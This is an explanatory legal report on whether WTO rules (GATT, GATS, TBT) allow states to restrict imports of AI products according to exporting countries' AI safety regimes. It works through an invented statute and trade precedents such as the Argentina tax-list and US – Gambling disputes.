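# WTO law and import restrictions based on other countries' AI safety rules

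## What would an AI import restriction look like, and what does the WTO require?

An AI import restriction based on foreign safety rules blocks AI products, or makes them more expensive, because they come from a state whose AI safety rules are weaker than the importing state's. The products can be services delivered over the internet, software files, machines containing software, or the specialised chips that run AI systems. Whether a government may lawfully impose such a restriction depends mainly on the agreements of the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose more than 160 members conduct nearly all world trade. The main agreements date from 1994 and contain no rule about AI. No WTO tribunal has yet ruled on an AI safety restriction, so lawyers have to argue from older disputes, several of them about food and fuel.

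### Why a strict state would look to its border

A state might require developers to prove that a frontier model is safe before releasing it. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier models, roughly, as general-purpose models capable enough to endanger public safety. Proving safety costs money and takes months, and the regulator may still refuse approval. A developer could avoid the requirement by moving to a state without one and selling back into the market it left. The strict state would then lose the industry while still being exposed to the risk.

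Trager and colleagues describe a wider version of this worry. A team that builds a safe, controllable system can lose to a rival that deploys a worse one sooner. One government can prevent this among its own firms, because they all face the same rules, but competition between governments may set off a "race to the bottom" in regulation. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, calls a state that hopes to profit from looser rules a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven. He expects governments with strict regimes not to tolerate one, because it would undercut both their security and their economic competitiveness.

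How many developers would move is uncertain. Belfield himself expects regulatory scrutiny to cost a small fraction of what it costs to develop a frontier model. If he is right, paperwork alone would drive nobody abroad, and a charge meant to recover the avoided cost would also be small. A refusal would give a developer a stronger reason to move, because it would lose the product. The case for a border measure is therefore strongest for models that would fail the safety test at home.

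Keeping a model off the domestic market also does little to stop someone abroad from using it to cause harm in the importing country. Trager and colleagues point out that someone could release a biological agent designed with AI far from where it was designed, and that AI-assisted phishing can target people in any country. An import restriction works against this danger only indirectly, by giving other governments a commercial reason to tighten their rules.

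So a legislature could have several motives at once, such as protecting residents who would use the product, shielding its own developers from cheaper rivals, or changing another state's law. WTO law treats these motives very differently. The agreements list protecting life among the permitted aims, but they exist largely to stop governments from shielding domestic firms. Attempts to pressure foreign lawmakers have led to some of the hardest WTO cases.

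### The example law

This report uses an invented statute, the example law, to make the legal questions concrete. The law bans anyone from selling a frontier model, or offering one to residents for free, without a documented safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. The idea comes from older industries. Belfield notes that builders and operators of nuclear power plants must produce safety cases, and suggests AI developers might have to submit one before a large training run. The example law instead requires one before the model is sold or offered for free. Domestic developers file their safety cases with the national regulator. The legislature can choose among three designs for the rules on foreign products.

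Under the country-based ban, the importing state keeps a list of countries whose AI safety regimes it judges adequate and refuses AI products from anywhere else. A model counts as coming from the country where its developer is based, because that country's government was best placed to stop it. A device or chip counts as coming from the country where it was manufactured.

Under the producer-based rule, a developer from any country may sell its product once it proves to the importing country's regulator that the product meets that country's safety requirements.

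The border charge lets in products from countries with weaker rules, but is meant to offset the safety costs that the maker avoided. If a safety case would have cost a developer $20 million, the importing country would try to recover some share of that sum on the developer's sales into its market.

The designs come apart when a developer's own conduct does not match the laws of its country.

| Design | Careful developer in a country with weak rules | Careless developer in a country with strict rules |
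|---|---|---|
| Country-based ban | No entry, however good its safety case | May sell, unless its home regulator stops it |
| Producer-based rule | May sell after filing a safety case | No entry |
| Border charge | May sell, but pays for costs it did not avoid, unless the law gives credit for them | May sell without paying, unless its home regulator stops it |

The country-based ban saves the importing country a great deal of work because it relies on foreign regulators to inspect foreign firms. But it blocks some safe products and lets in any unsafe ones that those regulators miss. The producer-based rule is more accurate, provided that the importing country's regulator can get enough information from a foreign company to judge its safety case.

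Four products will test these designs, and they reach the buyer in very different ways.

A model used over the internet stays on servers abroad. The customer's questions and the model's answers don't pass through customs, so to enforce its law, the importing country has to act against the provider, its payments or its network access.

Downloadable weights are the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Once one resident has the file, copies can spread without the developer's further involvement. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical products. A free download also has no price on which the importing country could base a charge.

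Customs can hold a device that contains an AI model, such as a household robot, at the border. But the model may change with the first software update after sale, so a safety case for the imported version can go out of date within days.

AI chips also pass through customs, but they contain no model, so requiring a safety case for a model does not suit them. A chip from a country with weak AI laws can be identical to one from a country with strong laws. A producer-based rule for chips would have to set requirements for the hardware itself. Belfield lists candidates, including location verification and limits on networking. A country-based ban on chips can hardly be justified by product risk and works mainly as pressure on the government of the country that makes them.

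### The proposals that come closest

The proposal closest to the country-based ban is the plan by Trager and colleagues. States would found an International AI Organization to set minimum standards and certify that jurisdictions, rather than firms or projects, comply with them. An assessment would cover whether a state has adopted the standards in its law and whether it can reliably enforce them. In the version Trager and colleagues sketch, a certified state would license frontier models above a threshold of training computation, the firms that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.

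Participating states would then prohibit imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions. This goes further than the country-based ban in the example law because it would also bar a robot assembled in a certified country if its AI model came from an uncertified one.

The proposal's structure comes from civil aviation, shipping, and the Financial Action Task Force, which publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering. Its boldest suggestion is that a state could lose its own certificate if it failed to write the import ban into domestic law. International agreements are usually hard to enforce because punishing a violator burdens each member that does it, and every member would prefer that another did. Under this proposal, enforcement would be the default, and a state would have to use political capital to avoid it. The paper acknowledges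 that such an agreement would be harder to launch and could collapse if a few key markets left.

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement is a proposed treaty that would restrict exports, so it needs no import ban. It is modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to states that do not comply with international safeguards. Members would withhold large quantities of the most advanced AI chips from any state without a certified regime for frontier AI. The plan could work with few participants, because the supply chain relies on a handful of companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. It also depends on chips going out of date quickly, since otherwise a state could stockpile them before a cut-off.

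Belfield acknowledges several objections. The agreement would encourage smuggling and domestic chip industries. It would also divide states into those allowed to hold a dangerous capability and those that are not, which is an old complaint about the nuclear treaty, and large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it. It could also antagonise China, although he replies that American export controls already cut off China's access and that his plan at least offers a way to regain it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) uses the proposal as an example of a multilateral treaty with its own verification body.

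A U.S. bill would apply a similar country-based ban to exports. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March, would halt the construction of AI data centres until Congress passes certain protective laws. Section 4 would also forbid exports of computing hardware to countries without comparable laws if the hardware is for AI data centres or for large-scale training and deployment. The required laws cover government approval of AI products before release, but also protection against job losses, limits on electricity bills, and union jobs at data centres, so a country with excellent AI safety rules could still be denied the hardware.

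The better-known Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026, seems not to restrict imports. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes international agreements, coordination with allies and "policies such as export controls" to stop superintelligence abroad. It contains no import clause, and neither does the list of measures in the earlier announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

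The bill could still keep foreign models out. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), developers would have to submit plans before development and obtain final approval before public deployment. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that advanced systems would need federal approval once a new department had written its rules. If that requirement covers foreign companies that deploy models to Americans, it works as a producer-based rule even if the statute never uses the word "import."

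All of these are proposals, and it is an open question whether any law in force already makes entry depend on the exporting country's AI safety regime. The EU AI Act, the most prominent statute to reach foreign developers, puts its duties on the provider and the product. American proposals to bar Chinese models single out China by name, without assessing its safety rules. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of national AI governance, includes an indicator for compliance reviews or market-access arrangements that cover cross-border AI services. A state could meet this indicator by reviewing only the service, without judging the provider's home government.

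A state that wanted to draw up a list would find it difficult to judge other countries' rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that national regimes differ in basic structure. Only some reporting duties come with a deadline and a penalty, and some evaluation duties attach no consequence to the evaluator's findings. Peru, Chile, France, Germany and Singapore write their AI prohibitions only as absolute bans, while other jurisdictions permit activities subject to conditions. An importing state would have to decide whether a few absolute bans are "weaker" than a long licensing procedure, and defend that decision to the country it left off the list.

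### The minimum of WTO law

Only WTO members can bring a case, so a developer shut out of a market has to persuade its own government to complain. Members include the United States, China, the European Union and, as a separate customs territory, Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. A panel formed for each dispute hears the case first. Appeals go to the Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear them since December 2019. A member that loses is supposed to change its measure, and may face trade retaliation if it does not.

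Members have made binding promises in two forms. Some are in agreements that apply to every member: the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) for goods, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), and the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement), which governs mandatory rules, standards and testing for goods. Others are in each member's own list of commitments, called a schedule. A goods schedule sets the highest customs duty the member may charge on each product. A services schedule names the sectors the member has opened to foreign suppliers, and on what terms.

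Most-favoured-nation treatment is the duty to treat like products or services from all members equally well. If a member gives an advantage to one country's chips, it must give the same advantage to like chips from every other member. The country-based ban conflicts with this duty because it sorts products by origin.

National treatment is the duty to treat foreign products or services no worse than like domestic ones. It applies to all goods, but to services only in the sectors a member has listed, subject to any conditions written there. Both duties depend heavily on likeness, which is whether two products or services compete closely enough for a fair comparison. If a model with a safety case and one without are "like", a law that treats them differently needs a justification.

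The GATT also forbids quotas and other quantitative restrictions on imports, including outright bans. Governments may protect their industries with customs duties up to the ceiling they have promised, but generally not by limiting the quantity of imports. The prohibition also covers exports, so the chip controls in Belfield's plan and in the moratorium bill would need a legal justification too.

A restriction that would otherwise breach WTO rules may be allowed under an exception. The general exceptions, in GATT Article XX and GATS Article XIV, allow measures that serve listed aims such as protecting life or public morals. Their opening paragraph, called the chapeau, forbids arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination and disguised restrictions on trade. The security exceptions, in GATT Article XXI and GATS Article XIV *bis*, in certain circumstances excuse action that a member considers necessary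 to protect its essential security interests.

A tribunal normally takes the questions in this order:

1. Is the product a good or a service, and which agreements govern the measure?
2. Does the measure break a promise in those agreements?
3. If so, does it serve an aim listed in the general exceptions, and is its link to that aim close enough?
4. Does the way the member applies it satisfy the chapeau?
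5. If the member pleads security, does a security exception excuse the breach?

The complaining member has to prove a breach, and the defending member has to prove that an exception justifies it. The TBT Agreement is different because it has no separate list of general exceptions, and a panel considers a product rule's aim when deciding whether the rule is a breach.

The legal appendix to Trager and colleagues' paper concludes that the proposed trade restrictions are, at first sight, compatible with WTO law. But it goes almost directly to the exceptions, with little discussion of which obligations a ban on uncertified countries would breach or whether certification by country would satisfy the chapeau. Its conclusion also depends on standards that many states have agreed on through an international body. A government that adopted the example law alone, using its own list, would not have that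 agreement to support it.

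## Is an AI model a good or a service?

Whether an AI model is a good or a service depends on how it reaches the customer, and the question is unsettled for downloads. The classification matters because WTO members have promised much more for goods than for services. The GATT's duties cover every good, but the GATS requires national treatment and market access only in the service sectors a member has listed. Market access rules out measures such as quotas on the number of suppliers. A government that never listed computer services could therefore shut out foreign chatbots without breaching either GATS duty, but it would need an exception to shut out foreign robots.

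Most-favoured-nation treatment, by contrast, covers services in every sector, apart from exemptions that members registered in advance, so the country-based ban conflicts with it however a panel classifies the product. Classification matters more for the other two designs. The TBT Agreement, a likely test for a safety-case requirement, covers only goods. The ceilings on customs duties, which could limit a border charge, also cover only goods. Soprana (2022), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that the GATS applies to any AI policy that affects trade in services, but that how tightly it constrains the policy depends partly on the type of service and how it is supplied.

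### Chips and devices

Chips are goods, and governments that joined the Information Technology Agreement, a 1996 pact on computer hardware, promised to charge no customs duty on many of them. But a developer who rents the same chips in a foreign data centre is buying a service, so a ban on chip imports would not prevent such rentals.

A device with a model inside is usually a good too. In *生成式人工智能对跨境数字贸易国际法规制的挑战与中国因应*, a Chinese-language article on generative AI and trade law, Chen (2025) proposes classifying a product by what the customer is really paying for. In a self-driving car or an advanced robot, the model is part of what makes the hardware work, so Chen would apply the GATT.

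An older ruling supports the same conclusion. When China joined the WTO, it promised to let companies import goods freely, but it allowed only one state-owned company to import foreign films. When the United States complained, China replied that its rule governed the content of films, and that content is not a good. In *China – Publications and Audiovisual Products* (2009), the WTO Appellate Body called this distinction artificial, because content can be embedded in a physical carrier and the two together can form a good. China's own tariff schedule had a heading for developed film. By the same reasoning, a robot is still a good even if most of its value lies in its model.

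It is less clear how far this reasoning goes. Roessler's *Appellate Body Ruling in China–Publications and Audiovisual Products* discusses a question raised by other commentators, whether a paper lottery ticket is a good or just part of a gambling service. A cheap memory stick holding a frontier model raises a similar problem. The film ruling suggests that the stick and its contents are a good, since a reel of film is also worth little without the picture on it.

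### Products that fall under both agreements

Many devices also depend on a service. A household robot may send its camera images to the developer's servers and become nearly useless if the owner cancels the subscription. Two rulings from 1997 show how WTO law treats such combinations of goods and services.

The first, *Canada – Periodicals*, concerned "split-run" magazines, which are editions of foreign magazines carrying advertisements aimed at Canadians. Canada taxed them at 80 per cent of the value of those advertisements. It argued that the tax regulated advertising services, a sector in which it had made no GATS commitments. The WTO Appellate Body found that the tax clearly applied to goods, because it was an excise tax on magazines. Duties under the GATT and the GATS can coexist, and neither overrides the other, so Canada's lack of GATS commitments on advertising did not exempt the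 tax from the GATT.

Later that year, in *EC – Bananas III*, the WTO Appellate Body held that both agreements can apply to a single measure. The European Communities had distributed banana import licences among trading companies in a way that favoured sellers of European and certain African, Caribbean and Pacific bananas. It argued that rules about bananas fell under the GATT alone. The Appellate Body disagreed, because the GATS covers all measures "affecting trade in services" and the licences affected wholesalers. It distinguished measures that affect goods only as goods, measures that affect services only as services, and measures that involve a service tied to a particular good. A panel can examine the third kind under both agreements, looking at the effect on the product under the GATT and the effect on the supplier under the GATS.

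If the example law bars the household robot because its remote model has no safety case, the exporting country could challenge the loss of robot sales under the GATT and the loss of subscriptions under the GATS. The importing country would have to defend the law under each agreement, and having no commitments in its services schedule would help it only under the GATS.

### Remote access and the four modes

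A model that stays on a foreign server and answers questions over the internet is the clearest case of a service. The WTO's *General Agreement on Trade in Services* (1994) distinguishes four ways, or "modes", of supplying one:

1. Cross-border supply: a resident types a question at home and a server abroad returns the answer.
2. Consumption abroad: a resident travels to another country and uses a service there.
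3. Commercial presence: a foreign developer opens a subsidiary in the importing country and sells from it.
4. Presence of natural persons: a foreign engineer comes to adapt the model at a client's office.

Members make separate commitments for each mode of supply. A developer may have the right to open a subsidiary in another country but not to serve customers there from its home country.

Cross-border supply is the relevant mode for most AI products. According to *Data-Driven Platform as Service*, negotiators in the early 1990s thought such trade insignificant in most sectors, and about 30 per cent of members' market-access commitments for this mode carry no limitations. Commitments without limitations may now protect foreign AI providers.

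### Computer service or medical service?

A complaining country has to show which listed sector covers the product. Most schedules follow a WTO list of 12 sectors and more than 150 subsectors, often with codes from a 1991 United Nations product classification. The computer services listed include programming, data processing and databases. A service is supposed to belong to only one category.

Chander (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Trade*, imagines a smartphone app that judges whether a skin lesion is cancerous. The importing country has promised to open data processing to foreign suppliers but has made no promise on medical services. Under the UN classification's rules, a specific category takes priority over a general one, and a combined service is classified by the part that gives it its essential character. Chander concludes that the app is probably a medical service, so the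 data-processing promise does not protect it.

The panel in *China – Electronic Payment Services* (2012) doubted that it is easy to tell which of two categories is more specific. It asked instead whether several activities formed one integrated service, and classified that service as a whole. Chander thinks this test would lead to much the same result for the app. The test can also help foreign suppliers. Chander argues that a country that has opened medical diagnosis to foreign suppliers should not be able to insist that they use domestic AI, because that would make its promise worth little.

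A general-purpose model is harder to classify because a user with one subscription might ask it to draft a contract, look at a photograph of a rash and repair some code. Chen matches each AI application with a service category: text generators with computer services, image generators with film and video production, and supply-chain models with management consulting. But a single frontier model can now do all three jobs. *AI, Job Displacement, and the WTO* argues more broadly that an agreement organised by sector cannot easily handle a technology that cuts across all sectors.

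An exporting country would argue that a subscription to an AI model is a computer service, because the provider sells general processing and the customer decides how to use it. The importing country could reply that the model provides a medical service when it composes a diagnosis, unlike a telephone company, which only carries a doctor's words. The exporter seems to have the better argument when the provider sells general access, since the model's legal and medical answers are not parts of a larger legal or medical service. The importer's argument is stronger when the provider markets a version for patients or law firms.

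The outcome of a case could depend on whether general access to a model counts as a computer service or each use is classified separately. Chander counts at least 77 countries with commitments on data processing, although some cover only part of the category. If general access is a computer service, many of these countries would have to justify a ban on the model as a whole. If each use is classified separately, a country might be free to block a model's medical answers but still be bound by its commitments on coding help. The example law does not distinguish between uses, so it would be open to challenge wherever one of them falls in a sector covered by the country's commitments.

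### Old promises and new technology

A defending country might object that no country could have promised in 1994 to admit a technology that did not yet exist. China made a similar argument in the publications case. Its services schedule, which took effect when it joined the WTO in 2001, listed "sound recording distribution services". China barred foreign-invested companies from distributing music electronically and said the entry covered only physical products such as CDs.

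The Appellate Body found that the entry covered both because its words were "sufficiently generic that what they apply to may change over time." If a commitment kept the meaning it had on the day a member made it, two countries could use identical words and have different obligations because they had joined in different years. China also argued that a panel should interpret an unclear commitment in favour of the country that made it, but the Appellate Body saw no remaining ambiguity.

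Chander reads the ruling as covering AI, so that a promise to admit insurance decisions from abroad would include decisions made by software. One could object that companies were already selling music online before China joined the WTO, whereas no one was selling general-purpose models in 1994. One could also object that a song stays the same whether it is sold on a disc or as a download, while an AI diagnosis replaces the doctor who used to provide the service.

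The first objection is weak because the Appellate Body's reasoning about generic words did not depend on what was already on sale. The second is somewhat persuasive for medicine and law, where a member may have been thinking of licensed people, but much less so for data processing, which machines were always going to do.

### Downloadable weights

No WTO tribunal has decided whether a downloaded file is a good. The strongest precedent for calling it a service is *China – Publications*, which applied a services commitment to music downloads. But that part of the dispute concerned companies' right to distribute recordings, and the Appellate Body did not have to decide whether the file itself was a good. *Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade* (2026) rejects a general "goods" classification for generative AI as legally and strategically untenable, and takes services as the starting point for analysing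 national AI rules. Tariff headings also fit downloads badly. Chen identifies a heading for recorded discs containing AI software, but notes that it covers only the disc.

On the other hand, downloaded weights are arguably a good, because the user gets a complete copy that can run without the developer and can be stored, altered or passed on, as a machine can. The same file on a memory stick would probably be a good, and it would be odd for its legal status to depend on how it was delivered. Goods also don't have to be solid objects. Electricity has its own heading in the international tariff system, and Chen mentions a proposal to classify data flows by analogy with it.

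Under Chen's test, the GATT covers models built into hardware and the GATS covers models used through the cloud. The test does not settle how to classify a downloaded model, which comes with neither hardware nor continuing access. Chen also warns against simply adding "AI services" to the GATS categories, because that could place products with the features of goods entirely under services law.

For the example law, the two classifications would have these effects:

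| If downloaded weights are | Country-based ban | Producer-based rule | Border charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods | Faces most-favoured-nation treatment and the GATT's prohibition on import bans | Faces national treatment in every case, and possibly the TBT Agreement | Faces tariff ceilings if it is a customs duty and a heading fits the file |
| Services | Faces most-favoured-nation treatment, and market access if the sector is listed | Faces national treatment only if the sector is listed | Faces no tariff ceiling, but national treatment if the sector is listed |

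If a panel applied both the GATT and the GATS, the law would have to comply with both. An importing country would usually prefer to classify model weights as a service, especially if it has made few commitments on services in its schedule. Any charge the law imposes raises a further issue, because WTO members' long-standing moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions has lapsed.

### Where does a model come from?

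The country-based ban needs a country of origin for every product. Customs authorities usually trace a good to the place where it last underwent a substantial change, and each WTO member applies its own version of this test. It is unclear whether loading a model into a finished robot would count as such a change.

Under the GATS, by contrast, a service supplied across a border counts as a service of the member from whose territory it is supplied. When a foreign company sells through a local subsidiary, the service's origin depends on who owns or controls the subsidiary.

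Suppose a company in Country A trains a model and publishes its weights. A company in Country C fine-tunes the model and sells access to it through servers in Country B. The GATS does not specify whether the service originates in B, the location of the servers, or in C, the location of the seller. If server location determines origin, the seller can change the origin within hours by moving the model to servers in another country. Country A has the weakest claim to being the origin, though it could argue that training is production, which the GATS includes in its definition of supplying a service.

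The example law depends on the country where the developer is based, but in this case there are two developers. If only the last developer counts, a company in a listed country could make small changes to an unlisted country's model and sell it freely. The World Economic Forum's *An Analysis of Generative Artificial Intelligence and International Trade* (2024) describes a hypothetical with the opposite problem. A Danish company buys a chatbot based on a Canadian model, buys a Chinese computer to run it, and so violates an imagined EU ban on Chinese AI products.

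The importing country can define origin however it likes in its statute, but the WTO agreements determine whose trade the statute has restricted. If the example law traced the model to Country A and refused it for that reason, Country C could complain that its company had lost the sale, even if C's safety rules were good enough to put C on the list.

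## Do the services rules forbid excluding AI providers by country?

The services rules forbid country-based bans in most cases, through two GATS duties. The market-access duty forbids such a ban wherever the importing country has opened computer services without limits, as the United States, the EU and China largely have. The most-favoured-nation duty applies even to sectors that a country never listed in its commitments, but it protects only services that are "like" each other. In the closest precedent, a dispute over Argentine tax lists, the Appellate Body left open whether suppliers from well-regulated and poorly regulated countries are "like" each other.

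### Most-favoured-nation treatment

Article II of the GATS requires most-favoured-nation treatment for suppliers as well as services. Mattoo (1999), in *MFN and the GATS*, concludes that a member therefore cannot make access depend on how open the supplier's home market is, unless it has registered an exemption or the countries share a regional trade agreement. The list of exemptions closed when the original negotiations ended, so a government that wanted a new one for AI would need a waiver from the other members.

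A law can breach Article II without naming any country. Mattoo imagines a rule that demands more qualifications from doctors trained in Country A than from doctors trained in Country B. The rule discriminates if all doctors count as "like" each other, but it may not if a doctor trained to a lower standard is not "like" one trained to a higher standard. The example law raises the same question about AI developers, and the most useful WTO discussion of that question comes from a tax case.

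### Argentina's list of uncooperative countries

Argentina was losing tax revenue to accounts its residents held abroad. *National Tax Regulation, Voluntary International Standards, and the GATS* (Delimatsis and Hoekman 2018) cites an estimate that they held $210 billion offshore in 2015, of which they had declared about $30 billion. A 2013 decree divided foreign countries into those that "cooperated" on tax transparency and those that did not. A country counted as cooperative if it had an agreement to exchange tax information with Argentina or had begun negotiating one.

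Eight measures relied on this division, and *Argentina* (2016), the WTO appeal ruling, describes each of them. The clearest was a tax on interest that Argentine borrowers paid to foreign lenders. If the lender was in a cooperative country, the tax office presumed that 43 per cent of the payment was profit and taxed that part at 35 per cent, or about 15 per cent of the whole payment. If the lender was in a non-cooperative country, the tax office presumed that the entire payment was profit, gave the lender no chance to prove otherwise, and taxed it all at 35 per cent. Other measures made it harder for companies from non-cooperative countries to sell reinsurance, register branches in Buenos Aires or move their investments back home.

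The country-based ban works much like Argentina's measures, which also sorted suppliers by a list of countries. A bank's treatment depended on what its home government had agreed to, however honest the bank was. But Argentina mostly made foreign services more expensive or cumbersome instead of refusing them outright, so the case is also a precedent for the border charge.

Panama complained at the end of 2012. After the WTO set up a panel, Argentina moved Panama to the cooperative list, although the two countries had no agreement and were not negotiating one. Argentina then argued that Panama, as a cooperative country, had not shown that anyone else was worse off. *WTO Complaints About Discrimination Against Other Countries* (2015) singles out this argument for discussion. The panel ruled on the complaint anyway, so an importing country could not count on ending an AI case by adding the complainant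 to its list.

In its 2015 report, the WTO panel found that all eight measures breached most-favoured-nation treatment. It rejected Panama's claim that three of the tax measures also breached national treatment. The panel reasoned that these three measures did not favour Argentine suppliers, because they only cancelled an "unintended competitive advantage" that foreign suppliers gained from secrecy in their home countries.

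Argentina also relied on the general exception for measures needed to enforce a member's own lawful rules. The panel accepted that six of the measures were necessary for tax enforcement, but found that Argentina applied them arbitrarily and unjustifiably, contrary to the chapeau. Argentina said it wanted tax information, yet it treated countries as cooperative when they had only opened negotiations and had supplied none. Panama had not even opened negotiations. Delimatsis and Hoekman call Argentina's inconsistency an "unnecessary own goal" and think the defence would presumably have succeeded if Argentina had applied its decree consistently.

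### Why the Appellate Body reversed the panel

A complaining country normally proves likeness by comparing the two groups of services and showing that they compete. If a law distinguishes between suppliers exclusively by origin, a panel may presume likeness without that comparison, because some of the suppliers will be the same in everything but origin. The WTO Appellate Body confirmed that panels can presume likeness for services, but said the presumption has less scope there than for goods, because a panel has to consider the supplier as well as the service, and domestic regulation can shape both.

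The panel had presumed that the services were like without first establishing that the presumption applied. It wrote that the difference in treatment was "due to origin", but also observed that a country's regulatory framework, and not origin as such, determined whether Argentina listed it. It then started to compare the services, found that Argentina's inconsistent list made this impossible, and declared them like "by reason of origin". The Appellate Body held that the panel needed either to find that origin was the only basis for the distinction or to compare the services properly, and it had done neither.

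Without a finding of likeness, no finding of a breach could stand. Argentina won the case, but no tribunal had approved its list. The Appellate Body emphasised that it took no view on whether suppliers from cooperative and non-cooperative countries were alike.

The panel had also asked whether Argentina's regulatory reasons could turn worse treatment into equal treatment, and the Appellate Body said they could not. Once two services are alike, the only test is whether the measure worsens the conditions of competition for the foreign one. A government that treats like foreign AI services worse therefore has to defend its reasons under the exceptions.

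The Appellate Body also called the panel's references to a "level playing field" misguided. National treatment guarantees suppliers an equal opportunity to compete, but it does not let a government discriminate to remove an advantage that a supplier gets from regulation at home. The border charge is meant to remove such an advantage. If it applies to foreign AI services that are like domestic ones in a listed sector, the importing country cannot avoid a breach by showing that the charge only offsets savings from weak AI law.

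### Are strictly and loosely regulated providers "like"?

Suppose Country B has a demanding AI safety law and Country C has none. Developers in both countries sell chatbots over the internet, but the importing country admits only chatbots from B, so Country C files a complaint at the WTO.

Country C would first try the shortcut, arguing that a developer in C could have as good a safety case as any in B, so the two differ only in where they are based. Panama made a related argument, that every distinction by origin has some reason behind it and the reason does not change the distinction. The importing country would reply that its list, like Argentina's, reflects the content of foreign law. It could add that C would join the list if it passed a better statute, even if none of its developers moved. This reply has a fair chance of succeeding, because the Appellate Body thought the panel in Argentina's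 case had to resolve a similar doubt. Even if the shortcut applied, the importing country could rebut it with evidence that safety law affects competition between the services.

The panel would then have to compare the services themselves. For goods, tribunals usually look at physical properties, end uses, consumer preferences and customs classification. The Appellate Body allowed panels to adapt these criteria to services but did not say how much weight each should have. Delimatsis and Hoekman consider end uses and consumer preferences the most relevant, because services are intangible and service classifications are coarse.

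The two chatbots probably have similar end uses. Both draft letters and write code, and many providers offer compatible interfaces, so a software company can often switch models by changing a few lines. Customers' preferences are less certain. A hospital might refuse any model without independent safety documents, as might a bank's insurer. The importing country would need evidence of such behaviour from its own market. Argentina offered evidence of this kind, arguing that when a tax haven agrees to share information, customers move their money to one that does not, but the panel never finished assessing it.

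The evidence on AI could easily show instead that safe and unsafe products compete. Trager and colleagues give the usual argument for restricting AI imports, which is that careless developers can overtake careful ones by deploying sooner. That can happen only if customers regard the products as substitutes. If a government had told its legislature that cheap, unsafe foreign models were taking business from safe domestic ones, it would find it hard to argue before a panel that the two do not compete.

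Chen is less sure that AI services can be compared in this way. A model's performance depends on algorithms and data that are difficult to measure, and differences in them could make two services unlike even if their functions are similar. A frontier model might therefore be unlike a small, specialised one. This does little to support the country-based ban, because the home country's safety law does not determine the algorithm, and two developers in the same unlisted country may have built very different models.

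Delimatsis and Hoekman object to considering foreign regulation when deciding whether services are alike. They think the services in Argentina's case were clearly alike and that tax cooperation was a matter between governments, not a feature of any particular bank. If home regulation could make a service unlike, governments could decide for themselves which foreign policies change the "substance" of a product, and escape the non-discrimination rules without satisfying an exception. The objection is a good one, but the Appellate Body ruled that home regulation counts if the evidence shows that it affects competition.

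A safety case covers a particular model, and buyers might well care about it. Weak law in the developer's home country is a much poorer guide to what they are buying. Mattoo makes a similar distinction in competition policy. He thinks a government may treat a foreign supplier worse if the supplier itself behaves in the way that causes concern, but not because its home market is protected. So even if a panel accepted that documented and undocumented models are unlike, the careful developer in Country C would still be like the careful developer in Country B. The finding would support the producer-based rule, but the country-based ban would still be in breach.

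The producer-based rule could still violate Article II, which also covers discrimination in effect. If a panel found that documented and undocumented models were alike, and nearly all the undocumented ones came from one country, that country could argue that the rule worsened its suppliers' position. If the argument succeeded, the importing country would need an exception.

### Market access and the quota of zero

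The market-access duty in Article XVI prohibits quotas on the number of suppliers and, as The Commonwealth notes in its summary of the rule, caps on the share of a supplier that foreigners may own. It also prohibits limits on the total value of transactions or the quantity of services. In a listed sector, a member can keep such limits only if it wrote them into its schedule.

In *US – Gambling* (2005), a dispute over online betting, the WTO Appellate Body treated a ban on remote supply as a quota of zero, rejecting the argument that a ban is not a cap because it contains no number. A country that has promised unlimited access breaks its promise if it admits only five foreign AI providers. It would be strange if the country could escape liability by admitting none.

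Critics of the doctrine worry that it could extend too far. Every safety standard excludes the services that fail it, so any standard could be described as a zero quota on unsafe services. The agreement restricts limits on quantity far more severely than requirements about quality, so a government could be much worse off if a panel puts its rule in the wrong category.

The country-based ban is close to a limit on quantity. Article XVI protects the suppliers of every member, and the ban allows no suppliers from an unlisted country, whatever they do. That is true even though, as the importing country would point out, the ban does not limit the number of providers from listed countries. Panama's own market-access claim failed because it concerned conditions for selling reinsurance, which the panel found did not regulate suppliers in the sense of the rule. That reason would not help the importing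 country here.

The producer-based rule looks much more like a requirement about quality, because any number of developers can qualify. It could become a quota of zero in practice if the regulator demanded proof that no developer could provide. A law banning superintelligence altogether raises a harder problem, because it can breach the market access rule even if it treats domestic and foreign developers alike. The importing country would have to argue that it had banned one dangerous type of system and left the computer services sector open, and it is unsettled how narrow a ban has to be for that argument to work.

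### What the United States, the EU and China have promised

In a services schedule, "none" means the member has kept no limitations, which is the strongest commitment it can make. The three largest AI markets all entered "none" for the cross-border supply of most computer services.

| Importing member | Computer services listed | Limitations on cross-border supply |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Computer and related services, except airline reservation systems | None |
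| European Union | Includes hardware consultancy, software, data processing and databases | None |
| China | Hardware consultancy, software implementation and data processing | None |

If general access to a model is data processing, a country-based ban by any of the three would break a market-access promise as soon as it shut out a provider from another WTO member. The ban would then need an exception, even if the importing country showed that the services were not alike, because Article XVI does not require the complainant to prove likeness.

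The American and European governments could hardly deny that their entries cover remote processing, although either could still argue that a medical or legal application belongs to another sector. China could also argue that a chatbot belongs under telecommunications, because its schedule also lists online data processing as a value-added telecommunications service. Under that listing, it admits foreign companies only through joint ventures in which they own no more than half. An exporting country would answer that the customer is paying for the computation and that the network only carries the result.

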